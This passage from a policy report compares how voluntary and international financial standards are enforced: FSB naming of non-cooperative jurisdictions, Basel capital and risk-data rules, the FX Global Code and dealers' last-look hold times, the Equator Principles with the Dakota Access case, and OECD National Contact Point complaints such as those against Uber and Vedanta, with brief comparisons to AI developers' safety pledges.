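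In 2010 the FSB started a tougher procedure for countries outside its membership. It examined whether authorities in about 60 jurisdictions, including members, shared information and cooperated with foreign supervisors. It first approached the weak jurisdictions privately and offered them a way to improve. Those that would not engage risked being named publicly and, potentially, having their financial firms' business abroad restricted. In November 2011 the FSB named two non-cooperative jurisdictions, Libya and Venezuela. Libya was in a civil war for most of that year, and neither country was a major financial centre.

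The threat of being named may have worked better than the short list suggests, since most of the others had agreed to improve. But it covered only cooperation and information exchange, so a member that shared information freely could weaken its capital rules, as the EU did, without risk of being named.

### The same assets, different capital

When a national rule matches the Basel text, RCAP teams do not check how banks apply it, even though banks can apply the same rule very differently. The Committee has therefore also studied banks' own calculations. In an exercise published in July 2013, it asked 32 large international banks to use their internal models to assess the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies.

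The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but disagreed about how likely borrowers were to default and how much a lender would lose. The Committee estimated that a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent could have reported anything from about 8 to 12 percent, depending on whose approach it used, although most of the banks were within one percentage point of the 10 percent benchmark.

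These figures are rough because the Committee had to assume that each bank treated its real loans to such borrowers like the hypothetical ones. Large companies and governments also default so rarely that there is little data to show which banks' estimates are right. But a gap of 2 percentage points is large compared with the 4.5 percent minimum for common equity, and it is nearly five times the effect of the 5 billion deviation in the example above. A review of the rules would not have found it, because the rules allowed banks to use their own estimates.

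The 2017 reforms limited the use of internal models and set a floor for a bank's total risk-weighted assets at 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. It is still unknown whether this has made banks' ratios more comparable. The Basel Committee says members must fully implement the changes before it can assess consistency again.

### The risk data principles

The Basel Committee's principles on risk data, known by their document number, BCBS 239, are more like a company commitment than its capital rules are. In the 2008 crisis, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular firm failed, because the figures were in separate systems. The Committee published the 14 principles in January 2013. Eleven set out what a bank should do, such as produce accurate figures for the whole group at short notice, and the other three are for supervisors. The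 largest banks had until January 2016 to comply.

In a November 2023 progress report, the Basel Committee found that only two of 31 global systemically important banks fully complied with all the principles, and that no single principle had been fully implemented by every bank.

The same banks, under the same supervisors, almost all meet their capital requirements, so a standard needs more than a regulator to work. Capital rules produce a number that anyone can compare with the minimum, and a bank faces restrictions if its number is too low. BCBS 239 calls for accurate, complete and timely data, and whether a bank's data qualifies is open to argument. Many countries have also applied it as supervisory guidance without writing it into a specific regulation. Meeting it is expensive, since a bank may have to replace computer systems built up over decades. Some of the delay would probably have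 happened under any legal arrangement.

For years supervisors mostly responded with more reviews and guidance. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, made weak risk data one of its priorities and published a guide to its expectations in May 2024. US authorities went further with Citigroup. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the group's main bank 400 million dollars over long-standing weaknesses in risk management, data governance and internal controls. The regulator acted under US banking law and did not need to show a breach of BCBS 239. In July 2024 it and the Federal Reserve fined Citigroup another 136 million dollars for being too slow to fix the problems.

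## The FX Global Code: market participants sign, central banks apply pressure

The FX Global Code is a set of voluntary principles for wholesale foreign exchange (FX) trading, in which banks, investors and companies buy and sell currencies. Firms sign it in their own names, as AI developers do with their pledges. But central banks helped write the Code and can press firms to sign and follow it.

### From rigged benchmarks to a common code

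Large investors often ask a bank to exchange currency at a benchmark rate known as a fix. In the early 2010s, the main fix was calculated from trades in a single minute around 4 p.m. in London. A bank that had agreed to sell a client euros at the fix could profit by buying them more cheaply beforehand and then pushing the rate up during that minute. Traders at rival banks used private chat rooms to share information about their clients' orders and coordinate their trades.

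Press reports exposed the practice in 2013. In November 2014, British, American and Swiss authorities fined six banks about 4.3 billion dollars. In May 2015, four banks agreed to plead guilty in the US to conspiring to manipulate the dollar-euro rate.

Much currency trading was outside financial regulation, so the British authorities also reviewed the standards that traders were supposed to follow. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2018), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, reports that the review found earlier industry codes gave little practical guidance, went too long without updates and lacked an effective way to make firms follow them. The review recommended a new code for the currency market.

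Central banks drafted the Code through the Bank for International Settlements, together with a group of market participants. According to the trade news site Finance Magnates, the private group's chairman was David Puth, then head of CLS, which settles currency trades. The first full text appeared in May 2017, and a new body, the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), took over maintaining it. Local committees in the main currency centres send central bankers and private-sector traders to the GFXC, whereas only public officials sit on the Basel Committee.

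The GFXC's *FX Global Code* has 55 principles, on subjects from ethics to trade settlement, and creates no legal or regulatory obligations. Some of its examples deal directly with the old abuses. One example of an unacceptable practice, reprinted in the GFXC's *Outcomes of the Three-Year Review of the FX Global Code* (2025), is telling others that a particular client is dealing at a fixing rate.

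### What a firm signs

A firm that wants to commit first compares its own practices with the Code and changes them where it sees a need. The GFXC expects this to take most firms six to twelve months. Someone with authority over the firm's currency business then approves a short statement of commitment, declaring that the firm has taken "appropriate steps" to align its activities with the Code. The firm may put the statement on its website or on a public register, or send it to clients.

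Some firms take the assessment seriously. QIC, an Australian investment manager, gave it to a group from its legal, risk, trading and human resources teams and repeats it in full every three years, according to the GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2026). But no outsider has to check the result, and each firm decides "whether and to what extent" it adopts the Code. This flexibility is reasonable, since a manufacturer that occasionally buys dollars does not need a trading bank's controls. It also means that a client cannot tell from a firm's statement what, if anything, the firm changed.

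More than 100 firms had signed by April 2018, according to the GFXC's *Press Releases*. The committee's global index listed 1,328 statements of commitment in December 2024, 1,388 a year later and 1,549 in June 2026. Most of the latest increase came from adding Indonesia's existing register of 120 statements. The GFXC reported only 18 other new entries in 2026, which leaves 23 of the 161 added statements unexplained. The GFXC (2025) also warns that the index may count some firms twice because they appear on several registers.

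Banks accounted for 64 percent of the statements at the end of 2025, according to the GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2025). Asset managers made up 60 percent of the signers on the buy side (the investors and other firms that trade as the banks' clients). Some buy-side firms object to the wording of the statement, and the committee supports reviewing it. Others see too little benefit in saying publicly that they follow the code, as the GFXC (2024) acknowledged. The committee has drafted a letter to companies, which some local committees have already sent, and is preparing another for large investors that have not signed.

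The GFXC revised the Code in 2021 and 2024, and each time encouraged signers to consider renewing their statements. Central banks renewed theirs publicly. All members of the European System of Central Banks have renewed, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Foreign Exchange Global Code of Conduct*. The GFXC's 2025 and 2026 adherence updates give no renewal rate for all signers, so the total number of signers may include firms that last compared their practices with the 2017 text.

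### Pressure without fines

The GFXC cannot fine anyone, but its central bank members are also customers. They trade currencies with commercial banks, for example when they manage their countries' reserves. The Bank of England renewed its own commitment to the 2021 version and said it "strongly encourages" its regular counterparties to commit too (FF News, *Bank of England renews its commitment*). EarnForex, a website for currency traders, reports that many central banks expect their counterparties to sign. This encouragement is not a requirement, but a bank that wants to keep a central bank's business has an obvious reason to sign.

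Membership of the local foreign exchange committees is another incentive to sign. Under the Code's explanatory note, some committees may use the statement in connection with membership, and EarnForex describes signing as a usual condition. Members get regular access to central bankers and some influence over the next version of the Code. This matters much more to a large dealer than to a pension fund, which may partly explain why banks dominate the list of signers.

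The GFXC also tries to get clients to do some of the enforcing. In 2021 it introduced disclosure cover sheets, forms on which dealers and trading platforms answer standard questions about how they handle orders. A client can compare the answers and take its business elsewhere. Uptake has been low. The GFXC attributes this partly to poor awareness and partly to the sheets being voluntary and separate from the Code, so a firm can sign the Code without filling one in.

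Some private trading platforms have gone further and required their users to comply with the Code, according to FX Markets' *Fast LPs accuse rivals of maxing out last look response times*. A platform can exclude a dealer that doesn't comply, but it would lose the money it earns from that dealer's trades.

### The British route into law

UK law gives the Code some force through the duties of individual staff. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, most employees of banks and other authorised financial firms must follow conduct rules. Rule 5 requires them to "observe proper standards of market conduct" in both regulated and unregulated work, but it does not define those standards for markets without detailed regulation.

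The FCA has formally recognised industry codes since 2018. Someone who follows a recognised code will generally be meeting Rule 5, and under a legal instrument adopted that year, the FCA will usually take no action over behaviour that complies with the code (FCA, 2018). The FCA first recognised the FX Global Code in 2019 and later recognised the 2021 and 2024 versions, according to the Bank of England's *FCA recognises the revised FX Global Code and UK Money Markets Code* (2025). The current recognition runs from 4 November 2025 to 3 November 2028, but the FCA may withdraw it earlier if the Code stops meeting its criteria (FCA, *Recognised industry codes*).

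FCA recognition protects people who follow the Code more clearly than it exposes others to enforcement. The FCA does not supervise compliance with market codes and will not act "based solely on a breach" of one. If it investigates a trader under Rule 5, it can use the Code as evidence of what proper standards were at the time, but it must still show that the trader was personally at fault. The Code remains guidance, although Rule 5 is binding and the FCA can enforce it.

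The FCA treats a recognised code as relevant to everyone who does that kind of business, and signers are no more likely than others to face action for ignoring it. A London bank therefore cannot reduce its exposure by refusing to sign the FX Global Code. By contrast, when consumer law treats a broken promise as deception, a company can reduce its exposure by promising less.

The industry resisted a stronger link. The FCA asked whether firms themselves, not only their staff, should have to observe proper standards in all their unregulated activities. Many respondents saw this as regulation "by the backdoor", and the FCA decided not to pursue the idea for the time being.

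Lambert (2025), in *UK Regulator Renews Recognition of FX Global Code*, argues that recognition could still influence judges, and that fear of the FCA's attention might persuade more investors to sign. This seems plausible, but Lambert also describes the Code as the benchmark for the FCA's judgements, which is too strong because the FCA calls such codes "just one factor" in its enforcement decisions.

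### Last look

It is hard to tell whether the Code has reduced benchmark rigging, because the fines, the prosecutions and a reform of the benchmark itself came in the same few years. Gerardo García, then chair of the GFXC, said it had helped, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Risk, Transparency in Focus for Global FX Code Review* (2024). A practice called last look is a better test of the Code's effect, because trading platforms record how quickly dealers respond.

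Last look is a dealer's option to reject a trade after a client has requested it at the quoted price. For example, a dealer quotes 1.1000 dollars per euro and a client asks to buy 10 million euros. While the dealer checks the request, the market price rises to 1.1002. Selling at the old price would cost the dealer 2,000 dollars, so it rejects the trade, and the client has to pay 2,000 dollars more elsewhere. If the price had fallen to 1.0998, the dealer could have accepted the trade and gained 2,000 dollars.

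The GFXC's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) calls a dealer's price check asymmetric if the dealer rejects trades only when the price has moved against it, and symmetric if it also rejects trades when the price has moved equally far in its favour. The GFXC accepts both, provided that dealers disclose which one they use.

Dealers have a reasonable case for some kind of check. They send quotes to many clients at once, and a request may arrive after the price is out of date or when several other clients have just traded on the same quote. *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* (Barzykin, 2026) models a dealer that chooses its quotes and its rule for rejecting trades. With the model's example values, the dealer gains nothing by rejecting trades if requests arrive within a tenth of a second of the quote. When requests take longer,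 the right to reject lets the dealer offer clients a narrower gap between its buying and selling prices.

The main dispute is over additional hold time, when a dealer has finished its checks but waits before answering. In effect, the client gives the dealer a free option on the next price movement. Typical price movements in Barzykin's model grow with the square root of time, so they double when the period quadruples. Some dealers defend the delay as protection against very fast traders who exploit outdated quotes. *A Glimpse Inside the Strange World of Last Look* (Lambert, 2021) reports that JP Morgan, which does not use hold times, disputes that they are necessary for competitive prices.

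The first version of the Code did not forbid hold times. *From BAML to UBS*, a trade press comparison of 15 banks, described the Code as encouraging transparency about them. In December 2017 the GFXC tightened its principle on last look. With a narrow exception, dealers should no longer trade on the information in a client's request before accepting it. The committee did not state until August 2021 that any delay beyond what the checks require is contrary to the Code, and it did so in a guidance paper that is not part of the Code.

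Public officials then backed the guidance. In September 2021 Guy Debelle, the deputy governor of Australia's central bank and chair of the GFXC, repeated the call for zero hold times at a London conference, and dealers rushed to review their policies, according to FX Markets' *Last look*. In November the FCA announced that hold times were "not consistent with the Codes" it recognised. *FCA move brings regulatory risk to use of hold times* noted that traders who kept using them now risked an investigation into their own conduct. European central banks included the guidance in their statements of commitment in February 2022, according to *European Central Banks Renew Commitment to FX Global Code* (Lambert, 2022).

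Around this time, Morgan Stanley and UBS removed hold times and Credit Suisse and Commerzbank followed, while NatWest Markets at first kept its own, according to headlines on *Last look*, a page of the trade publication Risk.net. In 2026 Barzykin, who works at HSBC, described zero hold time as current institutional practice.

In an early report, the owner of the trading platform EBS Direct credited the Code with cutting the top ten dealers' average hold time by more than 60 percent in 18 months, to 37 milliseconds, according to FX Markets' *Hold times collapse on EBS Direct as LPs cut last look*. The owner had an interest in reporting good news about its platform, but the fall is large.

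Lambert (2023), in *The Last Look…*, found the opposite trend in more recent data from another platform. In January 2023, four of the platform's top 20 dealers took on average more than twice as long to reject a trade as to accept one, and later that year nine did. One top-ten dealer accepted trades in a little over 30 milliseconds and took more than 460 to reject them. Lambert reports that all these dealers had signed the Code, but readers cannot check this because the names in the data were redacted. The GFXC lists differences between acceptance and rejection times as a possible sign of misuse, though a slow rejection does not prove that a dealer was deliberately waiting.

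Barzykin's description and Lambert's data may both be right. Barzykin, who works at a large bank, was speaking generally and gave no figures, while Lambert's data come from one platform three years earlier. Lambert still saw uneven response times on platforms with many dealers in late 2025, so the practice has probably declined among the big banks but not disappeared from the market.

Clients have done little to punish dealers for delay. In the 2021 data, which cover one client's euro-dollar trades with 25 dealers over a month, the dealer with the most trades took 261 milliseconds on average to reject a request, and the dealer with the second most took 658. Ten dealers accepted trades in under 10 milliseconds, and the client could have dealt only with them. Some fast dealers have complained of losing trades to slower rivals, so a dealer that follows the guidance may lose business.

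Dealers could sign the 2017 Code and keep their hold times. Many of the changes at large banks came only after the GFXC clarified its position and officials repeated it. The timing does not show whether the clearer wording or the official pressure mattered more. The 2024 review did not change the principle on last look, and the GFXC is now surveying market participants ahead of the next review in 2027.

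Public authorities kept their influence over the banks that signed, because central banks could still choose their trading partners and the FCA could still investigate traders. They have much less influence over a hedge fund that does not trade with central banks and has no staff under the FCA's rules. Hedge funds have also been among the hardest firms to persuade to sign.

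## The Equator Principles: bank-signed standards without a regulator

The Equator Principles are voluntary standards for banks that finance large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. A bank that signs them promises to lend only to projects that meet certain environmental and social requirements. Banks sign in their own names, as currency dealers do with the FX Global Code, but central banks and regulators have no role in the Principles.

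Banks sign the Principles, but the standards are aimed at the companies that build the dams or mines the banks finance. The bank is an intermediary, like a national supervisor under Basel III, except that its power over the company comes from a loan contract. The Seoul commitments have no such intermediary.

### Standards borrowed from a public lender

In 2002 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO invited project finance bankers to a meeting in London. On 4 June 2003 ten banks, including ABN AMRO, Barclays and Citigroup, adopted the Equator Principles, according to the Devex opinion article *The Equator Principles just turned 15. We should celebrate their impact*.

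The banks borrowed much of the Equator Principles' content from the IFC. Since 2006, projects in low- and middle-income countries have had to meet the IFC's Performance Standards, whose topics include working conditions, pollution, resettlement and Indigenous peoples' rights. Governments own the IFC, so a public body writes much of what the banks sign. The IFC is now revising its standards and expects to begin a public consultation in January 2027. Any changes will probably apply to the signatories' loans.

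In 35 richer countries, called "Designated Countries", the minimum is compliance with national law. According to the Equator Principles website, signatories assume that any high-income OECD member protects people and nature adequately, and do not assess each country individually.

The fourth and current version, Equator Principles (2020), is usually called EP4. It had 126 signatories in June 2026, according to *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) by BankTrack, a Dutch campaign group that has monitored the Principles since they began.

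### A dam, step by step

Suppose a company wants to build a dam for 1 billion dollars in a middle-income country outside the OECD. Several signatory banks will provide most of the money and expect to be repaid from the dam's earnings. The reservoir would flood the land of 400 households, many of them Indigenous. The Principles apply because this is project finance and its total cost exceeds 10 million dollars.

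The banks first sort the project into a category. Category A is for projects whose potential harm is significant and "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". A dam that displaces 400 households would almost certainly belong there. HSBC's *Equator Principles* page reports 49 deals in 2025, 14 of them in Category A.

The company must then assess the dam's environmental and social impact, including risks to human rights and risks from climate change, such as drought. It must consult the households in a suitable language before construction starts and set up a way for them to complain. Because the dam would move Indigenous people off their traditional land, the IFC standards call for their free, prior and informed consent.

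An independent consultant reviews all this for the banks. If the consultant finds that the company has no proper plan for replacing lost farmland, the company and the banks agree on an action plan, which in this example requires the company to give every household new land before filling the reservoir.

The banks then write the plan into the loan agreement as a covenant, a promise about how the borrower will act during the loan. The borrower must comply with the plan "in all material respects" and report on its compliance at least once a year, and an independent expert must monitor the project or verify the borrower's information. Commerzbank, which signed in 2025, reports that it includes such covenants in its loan agreements and monitors them for the life of the loan.

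The covenant turns the bank's voluntary promise into the borrower's contractual duty, which the banks can enforce without any action by a legislature. If the borrower starts filling the reservoir while 100 households are still waiting for land, it has broken its contract. The banks first work with it on a remedy. If it does not comply within an agreed period, they may declare a default, which would typically let them stop paying out the loan and demand early repayment.

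But the banks only reserve the right to declare a default, and they may not want to use it. They depend on the dam's earnings for repayment, so once they have paid out most of the loan, stopping the project would hurt them too. Their threat is most credible early in construction. The households are not parties to the loan agreement and would normally have no right to enforce it. They may not know what it says, because such agreements are usually confidential.

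Each bank must publish the number of its transactions every year, by category, sector and region. It names a project only if the client consents. The bank's report might therefore list the dam only as one Category A power project in Asia, although the client must put at least a summary of the dam's impact assessment online.

### When a bank breaks its promise

If one of the banks had instead ignored the Principles and lent without any covenant, nobody could have sued it solely for breaching the Principles, because EP4 states that it does not create "any rights in, or liability to, any person".

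The signatories have some power over a bank that fails to report. Under rules from 2010, such a bank first received a written reminder. If it had still not reported after three months, the association of signatories named it publicly, and after another three months the association removed it from the list of signatories, as 3BL Media reported at the time. The bank could rejoin by adopting the Principles again. BankTrack objected that the reports contained little more than the number of transactions, so a bank could comply without showing how it had treated any particular project.

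A company, Equator Principles Limited, replaced the association in 2024, and a small office handles the administration. The office checks that each report has the required contents, but it does not verify the data or check whether banks apply the Principles, according to Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*. But full signatories must have an independent review of a sample of their transactions at least every three years and publish a summary. The Seoul text has no comparable requirement. New signatories are on probation for around 18 months and must complete a review before they become full signatories, according to Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory*.

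The 400 households could complain to the dam company, which has to run a complaints process but would be judging its own conduct. They could also complain to the banks, but BankTrack found that only six of 50 banks it evaluated in 2024 had a formal channel for human rights complaints, up from two in 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BankTrack launches Users' Guide to banks' human rights complaints channels*. In many countries they could go to an OECD National Contact Point. The office of the Equator Principles would put them in touch with the bank but would not decide who was right.

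In June 2024, after a complaint from BankTrack, UN human rights experts wrote to the Principles' governing body. They expressed concern at its refusal to set up a central complaints mechanism and called an effective one "vital", according to BankTrack's *UN experts warn banking sector's Equator Principles on lack of accountability* (2024). The steering committee of the Equator Principles (2024) replied that existing arrangements, including project-level complaints processes, already met its obligations. It added that any change to the Principles requires a vote of the signatories. The banks that people might complain about would therefore have to approve the mechanism.

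### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The best-known dispute over the Principles concerned a project in a rich country, the Dakota Access Pipeline, which several signatory banks had helped finance. The pipeline carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois and crosses under the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe feared for its drinking water and argued that the US government had not properly consulted it. Thousands of people joined protests near the route in 2016.

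Under the version of the Principles then in force, a project in the US had to comply with US law but not with the IFC's standard on Indigenous consent. The banks could therefore argue that they had followed the Principles even though the tribe had not consented. ING, DNB and BNP Paribas sold their shares of the loan in 2017, but other lenders stayed and the pipeline opened that June.

In 2017, BankTrack, Indigenous organisations and other groups started a campaign for the Principles to protect Indigenous rights and rule out finance for new fossil fuel projects. The signatories revised the Principles and adopted the new version, EP4, in November 2019. EP4 tightened the rules for projects in rich countries, and the law firm Milbank advised in *The New Equator Principles* (2020) that banks might now ask for impact assessments and management plans for US projects too.

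EP4 also requires an independent consultant to evaluate the consultation with Indigenous peoples wherever a project affects their traditional lands or would relocate them, including in rich countries. If it is unclear whether they have consented, the bank decides, with the consultant's advice, whether to accept this as a "justified deviation". A dispute like the one at Standing Rock would now get more scrutiny, but the final decision would still rest with a bank that has an interest in making the loan. The Principles still allow finance for new oil pipelines. BankTrack credits its campaign for the revision but says the result did not achieve the campaign's aims.

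### How easily banks leave

In March 2024 JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo disappeared from the list of signatories. Citi had called itself a "founding signatory" in earlier reports (Sierra Club, *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities*, 2024). All four banks said that the Principles would continue to inform their work (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*, 2024).

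The timing of the banks' departure fits two explanations. The initiative had recently changed its governance and its rules for signatories. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* notes that US financial firms were also under pressure from Republican politicians over environmental and social policies.

Other institutions gave fuller reasons for leaving. The Dutch development bank FMO (2024) had left in January, after 19 years. It said that the new structure made this a logical moment to reassess its membership, and that EU and national rules increasingly overlapped with voluntary commitments. Nordea, a large Nordic bank that left in April 2026, said its credit processes now fully included environmental and social risks. Both said they would keep high standards, but they no longer owe the other signatories a yearly report or a review every three years.

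Ten signatories left voluntarily in 2024, twice as many as the year before, according to Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*. Taiwan's Bank of Kaohsiung signed in March 2025 and left before Nordea did, after less than the normal probation period.

When a bank leaves the Equator Principles, its promise about future loans ends, whereas banks in a country that delays a Basel standard remain subject to the capital rules already in force. Covenants in loans the departing bank has already made still bind the borrower until it repays the loan or the lenders agree to change the terms.

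The departures have not so far caused the Equator Principles to collapse. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks with climate targets, closed in October 2025 after many large US banks had left, as Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reports. The Equator Principles have lost only about a tenth of their 138 signatories, and new ones still join. Sweden's export credit agency signed in September 2026, according to the news page of the Equator Principles (2026). The number of transactions that signatories reported rose by 25 percent in 2024 (Equator Principles, 2025). That number measures how much business the Principles cover, not whether they changed any of it, and it may count some projects several times because banks often share loans.

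### Reputation or common terms?

The effect of the Principles is difficult to measure. Banks publish figures on the loans they made but not on the ones they refused, and the banks that signed may have been more careful than others before they did so. A convincing study would have to compare similar projects with and without signatory lenders.

BankTrack's research tests whether projects show signs of two basic requirements, consultation with local people and a complaints process, though it has no such comparison. In 2020 it looked at 37 projects in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower, all with finance under the Principles. For 24 of them, it could not find evidence that both requirements were met, including 16 for which it found evidence of neither. Some of these processes may have existed without leaving a public trace, but affected households would probably struggle to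 use a complaints process that professional researchers could not find. BankTrack then studied nine projects more closely, and local communities reported unsatisfactory consultation and no effective way to get redress.

Critics see the Principles mainly as a way for banks to protect their reputations. The initiative itself lists a better reputation among the benefits of joining, and banks received some of that benefit immediately, just by adopting the Principles. Wright (2011), in *Global Banks, the Environment, and Human Rights*, quotes the IFC's description of them as by far the private sector's biggest response to the debate on globalisation. In a 2022 letter, BankTrack and other groups made a different criticism, that banks may manage the risks to themselves and their clients quite well while still financing projects that worsen climate change.

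Defenders reply that the Principles set common terms for the market. Several banks often share a large loan, and if they all ask for the same assessment, the borrower cannot simply turn to the least demanding lender. It can also satisfy all of them with one set of documents. FMO praised the Principles for harmonising banks' approaches even as it left. The Principles also have influence beyond signatories' project loans. National Law Review's *EP4 What's New and What's Next* describes a trend towards using them to define "good international standards" where a law, treaty or contract requires these.

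The argument about common terms is persuasive for loans that include signatories. A US bank that has left will often still have to accept the usual covenants if it wants to lend alongside European signatories. But a company can avoid those terms by borrowing entirely from other lenders. Competition law also limits the signatories. The Principles' antitrust policy forbids them to boycott a project collectively, so when one signatory refuses a loan, another remains free to make it.

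## OECD National Contact Points: a complaint procedure for voluntary standards

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies on responsible conduct, covering subjects from human rights to tax. They are voluntary for companies, but 52 countries have a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that hears complaints that a company has not followed them. Households displaced by a dam, for example, could complain to an NCP about the dam company and the banks that financed it.

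### Voluntary for companies, binding on governments

Governments first adopted the Guidelines in 1976. Companies do not sign the Guidelines, which apply to any multinational that operates in or from an adhering country. A company therefore cannot leave them the way JPMorgan Chase left the Equator Principles, but it also breaks no promise if it ignores them.

The OECD's guidelines are voluntary for companies, but the *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2000) legally binds governments, which "shall set up" National Contact Points (NCPs). Governments must also give NCPs staff and money, within the limits of their budgets, and since a revision in 2023 they must submit them to periodic peer review. The scholarly article *Corporate Climate Change Responsibilities under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* describes the same division between nonbinding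 standards for companies and a binding duty on states.

The OECD Decision obliges a government only to provide a place where people can complain. Unlike a Basel standard, it does not call for binding rules on companies.

### A complaint, step by step

Any person or organisation can complain to the NCP of a country where a company operates or has its headquarters, and the complaint can concern the company's conduct anywhere in the world. In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch NCP about Uber. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), the alliance alleged that Uber had not properly examined how its practices affected drivers' safety, pay and hours, or how it blocked drivers from the app.

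If several countries' NCPs could take a case, they first agree on which will lead. The lead NCP then makes an initial assessment of whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the NCP offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation, which either side may decline. The drivers and Uber could not agree on the terms for mediation, so it never took place.

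The NCP must publish a final statement, even when it rejects a complaint at the start. If the two sides have reached an agreement, the statement discloses only the terms that both agree to make public. If they have not, the NCP should make recommendations where relevant and may also say whether the company followed the Guidelines. The Dutch NCP did both in a May 2025 statement on Uber. It found that the company had done too little to check whether drivers earned a living wage, had not consulted them properly, and had cut drivers off from the app without enough transparency or an adequate way to appeal. The NCP planned to follow up a year later.

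The Uber case took just over four years. Cases that NCPs concluded in 2025 took 29 months on average, about twice as long as the OECD recommends.

### How complaints end

NCPs have handled more than 900 cases in 25 years, according to the OECD's *Large companies need to turn commitments to responsible business conduct into action* (2026). They received 120 new ones in 2025, more than double the previous record, and closed 56:

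| Result | Complaints closed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| NCP rejected the complaint at the initial assessment | 26 |
| The two sides reached an agreement | 7 |
| No agreement, and the NCP found that the company had not followed the Guidelines | 7 |
| No agreement, and no finding either way | 16 |

NCPs accepted 54 percent of the complaints. They accepted 86 percent of those from non-governmental organisations but only 39 percent of those from individuals, who may not know what an NCP can deal with. Individuals filed 71 percent of the new complaints in 2025, so the overall acceptance rate may well fall further.

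In 2025, mediation took place in 12 of the 30 accepted cases and produced an agreement in three of those (25 percent), compared with 57 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2023. The other four agreements must have been reached without mediation. With so few cases, the rate can vary widely from year to year, but a complainant's chance of getting an agreement in 2025 was only one in eight.

It is harder to tell how often companies change their behaviour afterwards. NCPs planned follow-up in sixteen of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up on their recommendations in only six cases. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations, two had carried out none, and in the other two cases the NCP drew no conclusion.

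### Vedanta and China Gold

In December 2008 the campaign group Survival International complained to the UK NCP about Vedanta Resources, a British mining company. Vedanta planned to dig an open-pit bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri Hills in India, on a site sacred to the Kondh people, according to the campaign website Mines and Communities. The UK National Contact Point (2009) accepted the complaint in March and issued its final statement in September.

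The UK National Contact Point (NCP) concluded that Vedanta had failed to consult the Dongria Kondh, the Indigenous community near the site, adequately and in time. The company had also not used other means, such as a human rights impact assessment, to assess the effects on them. The NCP recommended that Vedanta start consulting them immediately. *UK reprimands Vedanta over Orissa mining project* (Ramanathan, 2009) quotes the British statement that a change in the company's behaviour was "essential". Vedanta replied that it completely disagreed, according to domain-b's *UK agency slams Vedanta’s Orissa bauxite mine* (2009).

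The UK NCP issued a follow-up statement in March 2010 (listed in the OECD's *Environmental impacts of a planned bauxite mine in India*), but the NCP had no power to stop the mine. India's environment ministry stopped it in August 2010 by refusing permission to clear the forest. The British finding gave campaigners a government document to quote, but it probably was not decisive, since the mine already faced protests and blockades, and India's environment minister had admitted before the finding that the project should never have been approved.

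In January 2014 the Canada Tibet Committee complained to the Canadian NCP on behalf of communities affected by a mine that China Gold International Resources operated in Tibet's Gyama Valley. The complaint raised human rights, environmental and employment issues, among others, according to the OECD's *Gold mining in China's Tibet Autonomous Region*. China Gold did not respond to the NCP's offer to help resolve the dispute.

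As a penalty, Canadian officials would take the company's refusal into account if it later applied for government support, according to the Canadian National Contact Point (NCP)'s *Final Statement on the Request for Review* (2015). The Canada Tibet Committee described this as a withdrawal of trade support services, which is somewhat stronger than the statement's wording. The committee also reported that the NCP had found its complaint partly substantiated.

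China Gold faced this penalty for not taking part in the complaint procedure, not for its conduct in Tibet. A company that attended mediation would presumably have avoided the penalty even if it conceded nothing. The penalty matters only to companies that want their government's help abroad. Few countries could impose it, because only 17 percent of NCPs, or about nine, tell the officials who decide on such help how companies have behaved in complaints.

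### Weak powers and uneven offices

The OECD Decision gives NCPs no power to demand documents or question witnesses. When a company declines to take part, an NCP has to rely on the complainant, outside experts and public sources.

Some NCPs also have very few staff. In 2025 the smallest had the equivalent of a tenth of a full-time employee and the largest had seven. Three NCPs had not yet adopted a procedure for handling cases that year. In 20 countries the NCP is part of a single ministry, which may have other reasons to stay on good terms with a company named in a complaint.

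Whether a complainant gets a verdict depends largely on the country. In the past three years, only seven NCPs have said whether a company in a closed case had followed the Guidelines. A company may talk more openly to a mediator who will not judge it later, but it also has less reason to talk if it expects no verdict.

The latest figures fit the second view. Among cases that ended without agreement, the share in which an NCP gave a verdict rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, while the share that failed because the company refused mediation fell from 59 to 39 percent. These figures are based on only a couple of dozen cases a year, though, and something else may have made companies more willing to mediate.

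A verdict can also be useful years later. In 2022 the UK NCP found that Bonsucro, a body that certifies sugar producers, had readmitted a Thai company without properly checking allegations of human rights abuses in Cambodia. The NCP contacted both sides again in September 2024. The two sides resumed talks on their own in January 2025 and reached an agreement almost six years after the complaint.

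OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, has long complained that the system gives victims too little. Its report *The State of Remedy under the OECD Guidelines* (2019) found that only two of the complaints from non-governmental organisations that ended in 2018 led to any remedy. OECD Watch (2024) still encourages people to file complaints, but advises them to do so as part of a broader campaign.

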